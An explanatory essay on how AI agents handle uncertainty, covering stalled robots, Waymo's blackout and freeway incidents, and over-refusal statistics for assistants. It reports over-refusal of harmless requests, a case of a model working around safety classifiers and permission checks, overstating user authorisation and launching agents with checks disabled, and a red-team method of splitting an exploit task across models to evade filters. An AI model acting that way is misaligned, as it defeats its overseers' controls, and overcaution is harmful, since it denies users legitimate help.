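A proxy agent must first learn its user's risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three approaches: imitating the user's past behaviour, following instructions in a prompt, and fitting a model to the user's choices. The data could come from users' self-reports, their actual behaviour, or surveys of similar people.

Researchers often measure risk attitudes with hypothetical gambles. In a multiple price list, a person chooses between a safe and a risky option in each row as the terms change, and the row where they switch indicates their risk attitude. In another method, the person picks one gamble from a list ordered by risk. In a third, the person chooses one gamble from each of many random pairs, and researchers fit a formula to the choices.

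These methods can give inconsistent results for the same person, partly because each task allows different mistakes. For example, a person may favor the middle of an ordered list or lose interest after dozens of random pairs. Small arithmetic errors can also be mistaken for an attitude to risk. Hypothetical choices also don't predict actual ones well.

The results also depend on the formula used to interpret the answers. One answer about a small sum can fit both dual and exponential utility, which predict very different choices about large sums. As a starting point, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest assigning users to general risk classes, which requires less data than learning a detailed model of each person.

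Gambles with stated odds also measure the wrong thing for an agent that is unsure of its world model, because they show how a person feels about risk when the odds are known. Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise concentrate on the wish to avoid bad outcomes, and treat aversion to unknown probabilities as a separate attitude. To measure that attitude, a developer could ask users to compare two plans with the same average chance of failure. Every model would put the first plan's chance at 10%, while half the models would put the second plan's at 0% and half at 20%. This is essentially what the insurance surveys asked, but with the average held fixed.

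### Language models and the unknown urn

An agent built on a language model may acquire an attitude to uncertainty from training, even if nobody chose one. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this with a version of Ellsberg's urn. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unknown mix. The models included Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 (7 billion). Most picked the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do.

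This result shows that the preference is consistent but not how strong it is, because the test recorded only how often a model picked the known urn. A model that valued that urn only slightly more could still pick it every time. Models might also be repeating a familiar answer, since discussions of Ellsberg's urn are common in the kind of text they learn from.

A better test would vary the number of red balls in the known urn until the model no longer preferred that urn. Suppose an agent considers every mix in the unknown urn equally likely and wins if it draws red. Under CVaR at 0.95, it would be indifferent between the urns when the known one held about 24 red balls out of 50. The number would be about 12 under CVaR at 0.5 and zero under the worst-case rule. Under all three rules, the agent picks the known urn when it holds 25 red balls, so the original test can't distinguish mild caution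 from the most extreme caution.

The preference was also fairly easy to change in some models. Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 moved closer to indifference between the urns when the experimenters induced sadness by steering the models' internal representations. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) also reports that language models' decisions under epistemic uncertainty are unstable. The urn results come from small models and may not hold for the strongest current ones, but a developer who relies on a model's existing attitude should test whether it changes with the stakes, the wording and the rest of the prompt.

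## Deployed systems: too much caution and too little

When an agent works among people, its attitude toward uncertainty affects strangers who never chose it. Deployed robots, cars and chatbots have caused trouble both by being too cautious and by not being cautious enough, sometimes within the same fleet.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot crossing a busy hall may stop and stay stopped while people walk around it. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stays where it is or makes needless manoeuvres.

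One cause is that forecasts of where people will walk become less precise the further ahead they reach. Suppose a person is walking down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide, and the standard deviation of the robot's forecast of their sideways position grows by 0.3 metres per second. Four seconds ahead, the range that contains the person with 95% probability is 4.7 metres wide. A planner that keeps out of this range treats the whole corridor as blocked, although the person takes up only about half a metre of it. In a crowd, the ranges for different people overlap and close the gaps between them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion.

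A less cautious planner could treat only the central 50% range as off limits, which is 1.6 metres wide and leaves a gap on either side. But there is about a one-in-four chance that the person will have moved toward whichever gap the robot picked.

Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertain forecasts have little to do with the problem, because a robot with perfect forecasts can freeze too. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide meets a group walking toward it with gaps of 40 centimetres between them. If the robot treats their paths as fixed, every route ends in a collision. It has only one candidate model, so it would stop under the expectation, tail-weighted and worst-case rules alike. Real people would step aside, but the robot's world model leaves out the effect of its own movements on them. Changing the robot's risk attitude can't correct that omission.

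The proposed solution was therefore a better model. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) built a planner that predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together, assuming that the robot and the people all try to avoid one another. They tested it in 488 runs through dense crowds. At nearly one person per square metre, it performed about as well as people steering the robot remotely. An advanced planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler one that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

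In these tests, the robot didn't have to give up safety to keep moving. But this result depends on people cooperating. Someone reading a phone may not step aside, so a robot that relies on cooperation still has to detect when a person isn't cooperating.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Machines stopped in public on a much larger scale on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Mijares Torres reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025) that videos showed several driverless Waymo taxis standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

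Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that their choice is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, but the power cut caused a spike in these requests, and staff couldn't keep up. Some cars waited for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

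A simple queue shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute. At five requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At fifteen, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front. (These numbers are only an illustration, since Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the waiting times.)

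Asking for help was sensible for any one car if it expected a reply within seconds, but one event made many cars uncertain at the same moment. The theorems on asking a mentor for help account for the number of requests an agent makes, but not for thousands of copies of the agent competing for answers.

An agent could allow for this by requesting help less readily when the queue is long. If a traffic light is out and an answer would take half an hour, the car would do better to treat the junction as a four-way stop, or to pull over if it can't proceed safely. Waiting in the middle of the junction can harm other people, including anyone in an ambulance behind the car.

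Some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. According to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff might have to free particular cars first to clear a jam. That is difficult if the remote-help system treats each car as an independent case.

When the city urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This resembles the solution to the freezing robot problem, because a car with this information is less uncertain about why a light is dark and can act sooner without accepting more risk. But Waymo also said it was adjusting the confirmation rules to suit a larger fleet, so some of the change may be in the cars' risk attitude.

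Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after Waymo's poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that its cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could be much worse for a system that depends on remote help, because it might damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply.

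### Waymo's cars in freeway closures

Less than a year later, the same company's cars drove on when they should have stopped. On November 5, 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

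The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on May 18 (KQED, 2026, *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept running on city streets.

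These incidents are only part of Waymo's safety record. In its account of the power cut, Waymo cited more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety. If its cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, and human drivers take over the banned trips, the ban could cause more crashes than it prevents.

There are reasons to doubt that it will. Waymo only expanded onto freeways in 2025, so most of those miles were probably on city streets. Some passengers will still take a Waymo by a slower route. A good overall record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. An accident that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 million miles of driving, and hitting a crew of road workers could be that rare. The DMV gave weight to a harm that had not yet happened, which is reasonable where the cars have repeatedly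 made the same mistake and a slower road is available.

Counts of injury crashes also miss much of what went wrong in both cases. They leave out a car that blocks a street for half an hour and one that drives through a work zone without hitting anybody.

### Why the incidents do not identify a rule

The cars may have been too cautious in the power cut and too bold on the freeway, but that behaviour doesn't reveal how they make decisions. Suppose a car has ten equally likely models of the road ahead, and one of them has the lane closed. Driving on is worth 10 if the lane is open and −40 if it is closed, while leaving the lane is worth 2 either way. Under the expectation rule, the car drives on, because the average value of doing so is 5. Under CVaR at 0.5, driving on is worth 0, so the car leaves the lane, as it also does under the worst-case rule. But if the car misreads the cones and all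 ten models have the lane open, it drives on under every rule.

These two situations look the same from outside the car, but they need different fixes. In the first, a more cautious rule would have kept the car out of the closure. In the second, only better perception or a wider set of models would have helped. Extra caution would have slowed the car at dark traffic lights without keeping it out of the work zone.

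To find the cause, an investigator would need a record of the car's candidate models, the weight it gave each one and the value it assigned to each action. The investigator could then rerun the decision under a different rule. Companies rarely disclose these details, and a system trained end to end may have no separate list of models to disclose.

The public figures are also incomplete. The DMV's account doesn't include how many closures the cars avoided, and Waymo reported how many dark lights its cars crossed but not how many times one got stuck. As a result, nobody outside the company can work out how often either error occurs.

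### Harmless requests that assistants refuse

Better data exists for language-model assistants, because developers test them on both harmful and harmless requests. An assistant usually can't tell who is asking. A question about a poison may come from a novelist, a worried parent or a murderer, and each possibility is a candidate model of the user. Answering almost any request could help someone do harm, so an assistant that planned for the worst conceivable user would refuse nearly everything.

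Current assistants are far from that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives results for requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Some requests were clearly harmful. Others touched on sensitive subjects but were fine to answer, and refusing one of these is called an over-refusal. Anthropic tested each model on its own and on its consumer service, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions, some of them about safety. The table gives the results as percentages.

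| Model | Helped with harm: model alone | Helped with harm: consumer service | Over-refusal: model alone | Over-refusal: consumer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Comparing the two versions of each model is the closest thing here to an experiment on caution, because the underlying model is the same. In every row, the consumer version helps with fewer harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, the system prompt prevents about 49 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and adds about 3 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones.

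Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how common harmful requests are. If users send 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects for every harmful one, the prompt causes about seven needless refusals for each harmful answer it stops. The prompt could still be worth using, because a harmful answer may do much more damage than an annoying refusal. But when a patient needs to know whether two drugs are safe to take together, a refusal may be the more serious harm.

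The pattern is less consistent across different models. On its own, Sonnet 5 refuses far more harmless requests than Fable 5 and still helps with slightly more harmful ones. Fable 5 is better at telling the two apart, much as the cooperative robot was both safer and less prone to freeze. Anthropic likewise reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

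Other comparisons fit the idea of a trade-off better. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model over-refused 0.06% of the time, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6, but helped with harmful requests more often, at 2.16% compared with 0.73%. Nearly all of the difference in harmful help came from questions about illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A generally bolder attitude should have raised the failure rate across many subjects, so this looks more like a specific weakness on drugs.

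Fable 5.1 has a similar weakness. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one test, it declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's graders counted many such answers as failures, even ones that discouraged drug use, because the grading is deliberately strict. Some public-health workers would call the same answer good advice, so part of the measured harm depends on how strict the grader is.

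### Filters, fallbacks and checks on the user

The near-zero refusal rates leave out another layer of caution, because Anthropic ran those tests without its classifiers. These are separate AI systems that check for misuse and can stop the main model from answering. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the classifiers stricter than it considered ideal so that it could release the model sooner. They covered most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including both correct detections and false alarms.

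A blocked request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. With such a fallback, a false alarm does less harm because the user still gets a good answer, if not the best one, so the developer can tolerate more false alarms. Waymo's cars had no equally good fallback at a dark junction.

Anthropic later loosened some of these filters for Fable 5.1. It let users look for security flaws in source code, which mostly helps the people who maintain a program, but still blocked searches in compiled software, which are more useful to attackers. The filters blocked significantly less defensive coding work than they had with Fable 5. The two models were about equally hard to misuse for an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts per task and learned each time whether the filter had blocked it. This is some evidence that a developer can reduce false alarms without a matching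 rise in harm by drawing a finer distinction.

Tests by outside experts suggest a limit to that approach. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known flaws, and never succeeded with that model alone. In four sessions, testers got a working attack by splitting the task into permitted requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Each request looked harmless on its own, so a filter strict enough to block them all would also block a great deal of ordinary security work.

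Verifying users reduces the uncertainty itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest version of this approach. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. Once the developer knows that a request comes from a hospital laboratory, it no longer has to give much weight to the possibility that the sender is a poisoner. But applying takes time, and a student or a lone researcher may find it hard to qualify.

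An assistant can also gather information by asking. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 raised concerns earlier in a conversation than its predecessor, for instance by asking what a requested item was for before starting work. In tests of cybersecurity requests to Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones. Asking is quick when the user is there to answer, but an agent working overnight may wait eight hours for an answer that takes its user five seconds to give. A malicious user can also answer with a lie.

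Asking too few questions also causes problems. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what a user intended. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. At a million outputs a day, though, a rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly 100 incidents daily.

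On factual questions it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 also declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though the gap was within the margin of error. Whether the extra answers were worth giving depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, then under the expectation rule the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and it should be higher still for a question about a drug dose.
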